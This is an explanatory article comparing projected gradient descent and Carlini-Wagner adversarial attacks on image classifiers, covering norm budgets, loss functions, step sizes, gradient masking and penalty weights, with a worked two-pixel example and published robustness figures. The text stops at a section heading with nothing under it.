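# Projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner attacks compared: norm limits, the confidence parameter and success rates

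## What is each attack trying to find?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack are two standard methods for making an image classifier err. Each starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and computes a small change to the pixels, called the perturbation (δ), that makes the label wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers run both methods mainly to test defences, since trying to fool a model is the most practical way to check whether it is hard to fool. The two methods solve different optimisation problems, so a 95% success rate means something different for each.

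### The classifier and its attacker

A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image x and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit.

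To the network an image is just a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, each between 0 (off) and 1 (full on). The set of all such lists is the pixel box. An attack has to stay inside it, because a pixel cannot be darker than black. (Some papers count from 0 to 255 instead. A change of 8 on that scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on this one.)

Designers usually train a classifier by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. During training, designers compute how the loss responds to each weight and adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss responds to each pixel. These responses make up the gradient of the loss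 with respect to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, computes this gradient efficiently.

Both methods are white-box attacks because computing the gradient this way requires access to the weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those by someone with full knowledge of the system. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue for giving the attacker this advantage, based on cryptographers' long-standing rule never to rely on an opponent's ignorance of the design. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands less informed ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

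An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The difference matters most when there are many classes. ImageNet, a large photo collection, has a thousand, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) objected in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that an untargeted attack there may only swap one breed of sled dog for another.

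The logit gap measures an attack's progress toward either goal. It is the highest logit among the classes the attacker does not want, minus the highest logit among those the attacker does want. In an untargeted attack, only the true class is unwanted, so the gap is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The gap is positive before the attack succeeds and negative afterwards. The usual formulas count a tie, where the gap is zero, as a success.

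The attacks also need a way to measure the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but decline to say which is best, on the grounds that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

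### The two problems

PGD addresses the fixed-budget problem. Someone chooses a norm and a number ε, the budget, and the attack has to do as much damage as possible without exceeding it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in the pixel box

Here y is the true class and L is the loss. The images within ε of the original form a ball around it, and in L-infinity this ball is a cube.

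Carlini-Wagner addresses the minimum-norm problem, in which size moves from the constraint to the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, and x + δ in the pixel box

Both attacks have targeted versions. Targeted projected gradient descent lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the true one. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model assign the chosen label, rather than any wrong label.

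Sources use different names for these two kinds of attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, classifies PGD as "FixedBudget" and Carlini-Wagner as "MinNorm". Chan's university lecture *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (2020) calls the corresponding problems "max-loss" and "min-distance".

The fixed-budget problem is easier to solve with gradients than the minimum-norm problem, because the network is in the objective and the constraint is a simple shape. PGD steps uphill on the loss and moves any point that leaves the ball back into it. In the minimum-norm problem, the network is in the constraint, which requires the input to be misclassified. As Cinà and colleagues point out, gradient descent cannot handle this yes-or-no condition directly because it is not differentiable. The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces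 the condition with a penalty and minimizes the sum of that penalty and the size of the perturbation.

A solution to the fixed-budget problem makes the model as wrong as the budget allows, even if a much smaller change would have flipped the label. A solution to the minimum-norm problem lies right at the boundary between two classes, so the model is only barely wrong, unless the attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter to require a margin.

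### The smallest adversarial distance

Both problems involve the smallest adversarial distance, d(x), which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on the input x. It depends on the model, the input and the norm, but not on the attack used. If the model already gets x wrong, d(x) is zero.

The minimum-norm problem is to find d(x). The fixed-budget problem is, in effect, to determine whether d(x) is at most ε, because a perfect fixed-budget attack, one that always finds the image in the ball with the lowest logit gap, would succeed exactly when this is true.

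- Suppose d(x) ≤ ε. Then the nearest adversarial example lies inside the ball, and its gap is zero or below. The lowest gap in the ball can't be higher than that, so the attack succeeds.
- Suppose d(x) > ε. Then every image in the ball has a positive gap. There is nothing to find, and more computing time won't help.

A perfect fixed-budget attack succeeds on an image x exactly when d(x), the smallest adversarial distance, is at most the budget ε. Its success rate is the share of images for which this holds. Cinà and colleagues define success rate the same way for real attacks, but with the distance the attack finds in place of d(x).

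The argument above applies to attacks that lower the logit gap, but PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss instead. This can change the result when there are three or more classes, though not when there are two. Suppose the model gives one image in the ball probabilities of 0.40 for the true class, 0.60 for a second class and 0 for a third. It misclassifies this image, with a loss of 0.92. It gives another image in the ball probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and classifies it correctly, but the loss is higher, at 1.05. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would choose the second image and report failure, even though the first is an adversarial example. An attack that checks each image it visits may find the first one on the way, but maximising the loss does not guarantee this.

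d(x) also depends on the attacker's goal. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, because an untargeted attacker can choose the nearest wrong class. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 1.36 when they used the easiest target class for each image, 1.76 when they chose the target at random, and 2.60 when they used the hardest.

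Those figures are upper bounds on d(x). If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.36, then d(x) is at most 1.36, and a closer example may exist. Similarly, if PGD succeeds at budget ε, then d(x) ≤ ε. If it fails, either d(x) is above ε or the search missed an example. Establishing a lower bound on d(x) requires a mathematical proof about the network, which Carlini and Wagner call substantially harder to put into practice.

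Each problem therefore gives a way to define a model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues list both definitions, one as the average, over inputs, of the worst loss within a budget, and the other as the average or median of the smallest adversarial distance. These quantities are well defined but usually intractable to compute exactly, so published numbers come from attacks that approximate them.

### A classifier with two pixels

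For a linear classifier everything can be worked out by hand. Take images with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a model with two classes. Let the logit gap, the true class's logit minus the other's, be

gap = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.3

The input is (0.9, 0.9), two bright pixels. Its gap is 2.7 + 3.6 − 4.3 = 2.0, so the model classifies it correctly, and the softmax gives the true class a probability of about 0.88. The cross-entropy loss is 0.127, and its gradient with respect to the input is about (−0.36, −0.48). Brightening either pixel lowers the loss, so the attacker should darken both. The second pixel has the larger effect on the loss.

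The attacker wants the smallest change that brings the gap down to zero. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the gap by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, which must equal −2.0.

In L2, a step of a given length lowers the gap most when it points directly opposite the weights (3, 4). A step of length r in that direction lowers the gap by 5r, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The smallest adversarial distance is therefore 2/5 = 0.4. The perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which gives the image (0.66, 0.58).

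In L-infinity, each pixel can change independently by up to r, so the attacker changes both by r. This lowers the gap by 3r + 4r = 7r. The smallest adversarial distance is 2/7, about 0.286, and the resulting image is roughly (0.614, 0.614).

Both images lie well inside the pixel box, so the box doesn't affect the result here. Chan works through the same inequalities for any two-class linear classifier. Deep networks have no such formula, so attacking them requires an algorithm.

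In the same example, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the lowest gap within reach is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, so even a perfect fixed-budget attack fails. With a budget of 0.4, the attack reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the gap is −0.8 and the model gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.69. This point is well past the boundary because the attack maximizes loss, with no penalty on perturbation size up to the limit.

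### Where the two attacks came from

People were evading linear spam filters by 2004, according to NIST, but the current methods descend from work in 2013, when two groups independently applied gradient-based optimisation to the problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and posed the minimum-norm problem of finding the smallest L2 perturbation that gives an image a chosen label while keeping its pixel values within the valid range. Since that is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss. Biggio and colleagues looked for maximum-confidence errors instead. Cinà and colleagues class that attack as fixed-budget, which makes the two formulations about equally old.

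Three years later, Carlini and Wagner looked for better ways to solve the minimum-norm problem. They tested their attacks against defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks found an adversarial example for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and designed for speed. It treats the loss as if it were linear around the input and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation, and for a linear model (such as logistic regression, or the two-pixel classifier above) it solves the L-infinity fixed-budget problem exactly. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times at a smaller size, clipping the image back into the allowed range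 each time. They noted that none of the methods they described guarantees a misclassified image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then used the iterated method, under the name PGD, in training a network to minimise the average worst-case loss over a set of allowed perturbations. Within this larger problem, finding the worst case for each image is the fixed-budget problem. The budget comes first in their formulation because robustness can only be promised for a specified set of changes.

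### Norm and formulation are separate choices

PGD works within a set perturbation budget, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attacks look for small perturbations without one. The norm does not distinguish them, because both methods have L2 and L-infinity versions. PGD usually has an L-infinity budget, but NIST lists it as applicable to both norms, and Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks against L2-bounded perturbations. The best-known Carlini-Wagner attack minimises L2, but Carlini and Wagner also published separate attacks for L0 and L-infinity.

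For the two-pixel classifier, all four combinations of problem and norm have exact answers:

| Problem | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, ε = 0.3 | lowest gap 0.5: fails | lowest gap −0.1: succeeds |
| Minimum norm | distance 0.4 | distance 0.286 |

The table's columns differ in norm and its rows in the problem being solved. Ordinary PGD and the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack are in diagonally opposite cells, so they differ in both. They often differ in goal too, because Carlini and Wagner designed targeted attacks and PGD is usually run untargeted.

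The loss function is a further choice, and labels in published tables can be misleading. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network correctly classified 94.0% of test images under a "CW" attack and 93.2% under PGD with the same number of steps. Their "CW" attack used PGD to optimise the Carlini-Wagner loss within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The 94.0% is therefore a robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack at a stated budget. It does not measure whether the minimum-norm attack, which can go beyond 0.3, would have failed on those images.

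## How does PGD search inside a fixed limit?

Untargeted PGD, despite its name, uses gradient ascent to increase the loss in small steps, returning any pixel that goes out of bounds to the allowed range. The L-infinity version has four settings: the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

### The algorithm line by line

In the code of Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, an untargeted run on an image x with true class y goes like this:

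1. Add random noise to x, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. This is the starting image.
2. Feed the current image to the network and compute the cross-entropy loss for class y.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Replace each entry of the gradient by its sign (+1, −1 or 0), multiply by α, and add the result to the image.
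5. Clip every pixel to within ε of its value in x.
6. Clip every pixel to between 0 and 1.
7. Return to line 2 until the steps run out.

Lines 5 and 6 are the projection in the name. To project a point onto a set is to move it to the nearest point of the set, which is easy here because the L-infinity ball and the pixel box both limit each pixel separately. A pixel that began at 0.9, with a budget of 0.25, may lie anywhere from 0.65 to 1, and clipping it to that interval is the whole projection. (An L2 ball ties the pixels together and needs a different formula.)

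Restarts repeat the whole PGD search from new random starting points. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe this procedure in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, where the attack keeps the worst image from any step of any run. An input counts as robust only if every run fails on it, so the attack on that input can stop once it finds one misclassified image.

The step size α has to be chosen together with the number of steps, because their product limits how far each pixel can move. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit ε of 0.3. Each pixel can therefore move at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that randomly starts near one edge can't reach the other. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, which is enough to reach any corner of the ball from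 any start.

Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, and rounding to those levels can make a successful PGD image fail. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) noticed this in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, so they tested a rounded copy of the image at every step and counted a success only if that copy fooled the model.

### Why the step uses only signs

Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the entries of the gradient. For a small step δ, the loss changes by roughly

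g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

If no pixel may move by more than α, each term of the linear estimate can be maximised separately. The first term is largest when δ₁ has size α and the same sign as g₁, which contributes α|g₁|. Choosing the other entries of δ the same way gives the largest possible total, α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section had a gradient of about (−0.36, −0.48) at its starting image. With α = 0.1, the sign step is (−0.1, −0.1) and the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.083. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that the larger change is also 0.1, is (−0.075, −0.1), and its estimated rise is 0.075.

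This argument covers a single step over which the loss is nearly linear. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Repeating the best single step may also not give the best sequence of steps. Lin and colleagues object that taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, which indicates how much changing that pixel helps. Gowal and colleagues got their most consistent results from Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, although using the sign worked better on some models.

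### The run on two pixels

In this example, PGD attacks the same classifier, with gap = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.3, and starts from the original image (0.9, 0.9) without random noise. Both entries of the loss gradient are negative everywhere, so each step darkens both pixels by 0.1 until clipping limits the change.

| Step | Image, ε = 0.25 | Gap | Image, ε = 0.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.90) | 2.0 | (0.90, 0.90) | 2.0 |
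| 1 | (0.80, 0.80) | 1.3 | (0.80, 0.80) | 1.3 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.6 | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.25 | (0.60, 0.60) | −0.1 |
| 4 | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.25 | (0.60, 0.60) | −0.1 |

At ε = 0.25, the third step would reach (0.6, 0.6), but clipping returns it to (0.65, 0.65). Every later step ends at the same point, so the gap stays at 0.25. PGD can't succeed at this limit because the nearest adversarial example is 0.286 away, outside the ball. At ε = 0.3, the third step succeeds.

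A random start changes only the path here. Suppose ε = 0.25 and the noise is (+0.2, −0.1). Adding the noise to the input (0.9, 0.9) gives (1.1, 0.8), and clipping to the valid pixel range gives (1.0, 0.8). The next steps go through (0.9, 0.7), (0.8, 0.65) and (0.7, 0.65) to (0.65, 0.65), the same corner as before.

With a budget of 0.4, PGD takes a fourth step to (0.5, 0.5), although the image at (0.6, 0.6) already fooled the model. Cross-entropy loss rises faster once the label has flipped. With two classes, the rate at which the loss rises as the gap falls equals the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.12 at the original image, 0.52 at (0.6, 0.6) and 0.69 at (0.5, 0.5). The size of a finished PGD perturbation therefore mostly reflects the chosen budget and is a poor guide to how much change the image needed.

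### Do all starts end equally well?

In the two-pixel example, every start leads to the same corner. But a deep network's loss can have many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss, and PGD may stop at a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each image and ran it until the loss levelled off.

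The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that PGD generates against them throughout training. The group conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find significantly better maxima than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack.

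Madry et al.'s adversarially trained networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, under 100 steps with 20 restarts, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under 20 steps. They knew of no earlier networks that had reached such accuracy against so broad a set of attacks. The MNIST results also suggest that restarts can help even when the final losses cluster, since two runs with nearly equal losses can end on opposite sides of a class boundary. A single start of 100 steps left 91.8% accuracy, so the extra starts broke another 2.5% of the images.

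The group released a network for each dataset and invited attacks. On the *mnist challenge* (2017) leaderboard, PGD with 50 restarts initially reduced accuracy to 89.62%, and the best entry when submissions closed in 2022 reduced it to 88.00%. The Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients, reached 88.25%. Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its settings. On *cifar10 challenge* (2017), a single 20-step run left 47.04% accuracy and ten restarts left 45.21%; Gowal and colleagues later reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.03%. The conjecture therefore held up fairly well for these two networks, since years of more sophisticated attacks lowered accuracy by only about one to three percentage points, and some of that came from restarts alone.

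PGD was much worse at finding adversarial examples on networks with other kinds of training. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training. An MNIST network with this defence kept 70.6% accuracy under PGD's default settings at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% when PGD used more and larger steps, and to 5.0% when 10,000 restarts were added. The same sequence of attacks reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

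Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images, much as Mądry's group had done, but for a network trained with clean logit pairing, a related defence. For some images, only a rare starting point led to a loss above 2.3, where the true class has a probability below one in ten and a ten-class model must be wrong. Losses cluster tightly only for some networks, so an evaluator can't assume they will for a new defence.

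PGD can get stuck even on a linear model if there are three classes. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a single pixel, using minus the logit gap as the loss. Brightening the pixel raises one wrong class's logit toward the true class's, but never above it within the budget. The attack succeeds only if the pixel is darkened, which lifts the other wrong class's logit above the true class's. Because the loss depends only on the wrong class with the highest logit, a run that starts on the bright side keeps brightening the pixel until it reaches the limit, and fails. Half the starts fail, so two restarts succeed with probability 75%.

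Their remedy, called MultiTargeted, assigns each restart one wrong class and raises that class's logit relative to the true one. On a linear model, with at least one restart per wrong class, this provably finds the worst image in the ball. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. MultiTargeted is also a first-order attack, so it is a small but clear exception to the idea that gradients alone can't improve on PGD.

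### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Multiplying all the logits of the two-pixel classifier by 100 leaves every prediction and adversarial distance unchanged, but raises the logit gap at (0.9, 0.9) from 2 to 200. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor, and that probability is now about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting image, and at ε = 0.3 it fails on an input where it previously succeeded in three steps.

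A small gradient harms the attack only when the computer's limited precision distorts it, since the sign of a tiny number is still +1 or −1. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies both underflow, where a value becomes zero, and rounding as causes. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist.

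Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made PGD effective again. Yu and colleagues later ran 100-step PGD on the same defence with different losses. The defence's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, and 40.07% under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

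That loss is minus the logit gap. It contains no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident. On the rescaled two-pixel classifier, the gradient is (−300, −400). Its signs are correct, and PGD succeeds in three steps as before.

A gain of 39 points is unusual. On the other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues attacked in L-infinity, switching from cross-entropy to the logit-gap loss changed robust accuracy by between -2.7 and +1 points, and on all five of their MNIST networks cross-entropy was very slightly stronger. An evaluator who tries only one loss will usually get a nearly correct robust accuracy, but the error will occasionally be tens of points.

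The logit-gap loss has troubles of its own. Lin and colleagues watched a targeted run in which two unwanted classes took turns in the lead. Each step pushed down the current leader, the other one rose, and the target class never got to the top. Croce and Hein raise a different objection, which is that the loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides by a second difference:

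DLR = −(logit gap) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Logits of 500, 300 and 100 give the same loss. The formula needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for the two-pixel classifier. Across 43 defended networks, Croce and Hein found that the logit-gap loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

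Rescaling the logits before each step, as Yu and colleagues do, can also make cross-entropy work; on the masked defence this gave 40.12%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between losses during a single run. For one CIFAR-10 network, the three usual losses gave robust accuracies between 51.88% and 56.00%, and alternating among all three gave 51.41%.

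### When the step size is wrong

A short step can leave PGD at a minor local maximum of the loss or far from the edge of the ball, while a long one can make it jump back and forth over the best point. Mosbach's group got their drop from 70.6% to 39.0% by raising the step size from 0.01 to about 0.2 and the number of steps from 40 to 200, without changing the loss or adding restarts. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual setup (gradient signs, cross-entropy loss and a constant step of around ε/10) was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested in a year. They recommend starting with Adam, the logit-gap loss and a step size that shrinks during the run, then tuning for each model.

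An evaluator who tunes PGD by hand may do it badly, perhaps when testing their own defence. More steps don't necessarily compensate. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) also reports that the loss flattened before the end of 20-step runs on small clothing images. An attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50.

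Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size by itself. It starts with a huge step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at set points, which for a 100-step run come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step size if either of these holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since then.

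After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far and continues from there. It searches the whole ball early on and later refines the most promising region. For momentum, each update adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. The user sets only the number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six ordinary PGD variants on each of the 43 networks. Auto-PGD was stronger on 32 of them with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit-gap loss and 35 with DLR. It was weaker mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best single PGD setting with cross-entropy left a mean robust accuracy of 54.84%, while Auto-PGD left 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. No step-size rule helps when the gradient is zero. On the masked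 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble built around Auto-PGD, reduced it to 40.22%.

Lin and colleagues question the projection step because the gradient is computed without accounting for the clipping that follows. Updates can therefore keep pushing pixels against the edge of the ball while the adversarial examples lie in another direction. Their attack lets the image leave the ball temporarily and adds a penalty for every pixel outside it. Minimum-norm attacks also use a penalty, but here the final image must still be within ε of the original.

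### PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss

Many papers call PGD with the logit-gap loss "CW" or "C&W". This attack is still PGD and keeps the perturbation inside the norm ball, but readers may mistake it for the minimum-norm Carlini-Wagner attack because of the name.

The "CW" result of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, described in the previous section, is an early case. Their "CW+" row shows 93.9%, compared with 94.0% for "CW", and uses the same attack with the confidence parameter κ set to 50. This parameter is the lead in logits that the attack requires for a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the "CW" row shows 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy.

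The script *pgd attack*, which follows the Mądry group's code, has a "cw" option that sets κ to 50. It computes the loss −max(gap + 50, 0), which rises until a wrong class leads by 50 logits. A large κ keeps the loss from going flat when the label flips, but it doesn't change how far the image may move, because the script clips the image the same way as for cross-entropy. On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.3, the wrong class can lead by at most 0.1, whatever the value of κ.

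*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses the label "C&W" for PGD with a different loss. It reports that, as the budget used in training grew, accuracy rose under PGD and fell under "C&W". Both attacks search inside the same ball, so the networks had become harder to attack with one loss and easier to attack with the other. The label might lead a reader to conclude instead that the networks resisted small changes but not larger ones.

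*AGFT* (2026) still lists Carlini-Wagner among its strong attacks, but explains that it optimises the Carlini-Wagner objective with a fixed step size and projects onto the L-infinity ball after every step. *mnist challenge* avoids the ambiguity by writing "PGD on the CW loss". When a paper doesn't explain which attack it ran, the best clue is the unit of the result. An accuracy at a stated L-infinity limit suggests PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* runs the original L2 attack, describes it as unbounded, and reports the mean L2 size of the perturbations instead of an accuracy.

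## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change?

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack replaces the requirement of misclassification with a penalty, adds that penalty to the squared size of the perturbation, and uses gradient descent to reduce the sum.

### Turning the condition into a penalty

The first ingredient is a function f of the image that is at most zero exactly when the attack has succeeded. The logit gap already has this property, so the attack uses

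f(x + δ) = max(gap, 0)

and minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

over all perturbations δ that keep the image in the pixel box. The number c is the penalty weight. It sets how much a lower gap is worth compared with a smaller perturbation. (In the full formula, minus the confidence parameter κ takes the place of the 0. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main results, and so does everything in this section.)

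Squaring the norm simplifies the gradient without changing which perturbation is smallest. The gradient of ‖δ‖² is 2δ, which is defined even at the starting image, where the unsquared norm is not differentiable.

While the model still gives an unwanted label, the penalty pushes the image toward the class boundary and the size term pulls it back toward the original. Once the label flips, f is zero and only the size term acts, so the image moves back until it recrosses the boundary and the penalty returns. A successful run therefore ends up near the boundary, whereas PGD keeps going until it reaches the edge of its ball.

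### Keeping the pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping the image inside the pixel box:

- *Projected gradient descent* takes a step and then clips every pixel to between 0 and 1. In this comparison the name refers only to the pixel box. There is no ε and no ball around the original, so this is not the PGD attack.
- *Clipped gradient descent* lets the pixel values wander and clips them only inside the loss. A value that has gone well past 1 then has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent gets no signal to bring it back.
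- *Change of variables* writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, whatever w is.

They chose the third for the finished attack. A pixel at 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10, and one at 0.5 to w = 0. The two-pixel classifier's nearest adversarial example in L2, the image (0.66, 0.58), corresponds to w = (0.33, 0.16). The drawback is that pixels close to black or white respond weakly to w. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.5 half as far, one at 0.9 only 0.18 times as far, and one at 0.999 only 0.002 times as far. At exactly 0 or 1, w would be infinite, so the code shrinks the range of pixel values very slightly before converting the image.

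Carlini and Wagner used Adam to minimise the objective. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but took much longer. Optimisers such as Adam, which carry information from one step to the next, work poorly when the image is clipped after each step. In a later benchmark, Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size does not affect the length of the step, and that few use Adam or momentum.

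### What c does on two pixels

The two-pixel classifier starts with a gap of 2.0, and a step of length r in the best direction lowers the gap by 5r. Along that direction the objective is

r² + c · max(2 − 5r, 0)

Before the boundary, the size term has slope 2r and the penalty has slope −5c. They balance at r = 2.5c. If 2.5c is more than 0.4, the image reaches the boundary first, the penalty switches off, and there is no reason to go further. The minimiser is therefore at

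r = min(2.5c, 0.4)

With c = 0.1, the best perturbation has length 0.25 and leaves a gap of 0.75, so the attack fails even though the optimiser found the exact minimum. The attack fails for every c below 0.16. From 0.16 upwards, the best perturbation has length 0.4, the smallest adversarial distance, and raising c to 1 or 1,000 doesn't change it.

Carlini and Wagner plotted the same relationship for a real MNIST network, for c from 0.01 to 100. Below about 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, much as in the toy example. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the distance grew with c, which doesn't happen in the two-pixel formula.

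### Is there always a c that gives the right answer?

Carlini and Wagner justify the penalty by asserting, without proof, that for some c the penalised problem has the same solution as the original constrained one. The theory of exact penalties, which dates from the 1960s, gives the conditions under which this is true.

The shape of f affects whether the attack succeeds. The function max(gap, 0) has a kink at the boundary, where its slope drops abruptly to zero. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, explains that if the penalty's slope stays above some positive number just outside the region of success, a finite c is enough to outweigh what the size term gains by stopping short. A squared penalty lacks this property because it flattens out near the boundary. On the two-pixel classifier, c · max(gap, 0)² gives r = 10c/(1 + 25c), which is 0.385 at c = 1 and 0.398 at c = 10.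 It never reaches 0.4, so this version of the attack would always stop short of success. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) makes the general point that a smooth penalty is usually not exact.

A smooth f can still work if it keeps falling after the boundary, but then c must be set exactly. One example is the softplus of the gap, log(1 + e^gap), a rounded version of max(gap, 0). In the two-pixel case, its minimiser is on the boundary, at 0.4, only when c is 0.32. A smaller c fails to reach the boundary, and c = 1 overshoots to 0.62. With max(gap, 0), any c above 0.16 works.

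Zhou and Lange (2011) show in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* that the threshold c must exceed is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable objective worsens as the constraint tightens. In this example, requiring the gap to be −0.01 instead of 0 raises the smallest squared distance from 0.16 to about 0.1616, a rate of 0.16. The threshold therefore differs from image to image, and nobody knows it before running the attack.

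Zhou and Lange's result covers the overall minimum when the problem is convex. Otherwise, it shows only that the constrained solution is a local minimum of the penalised objective. Neural networks fall into the second case because their misclassified images do not form a convex set. The claim is therefore plausible for networks as long as the gap doesn't go flat near the boundary, but it concerns only where the minima are, and gradient descent may settle at a different one.

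### Why a large c still does harm

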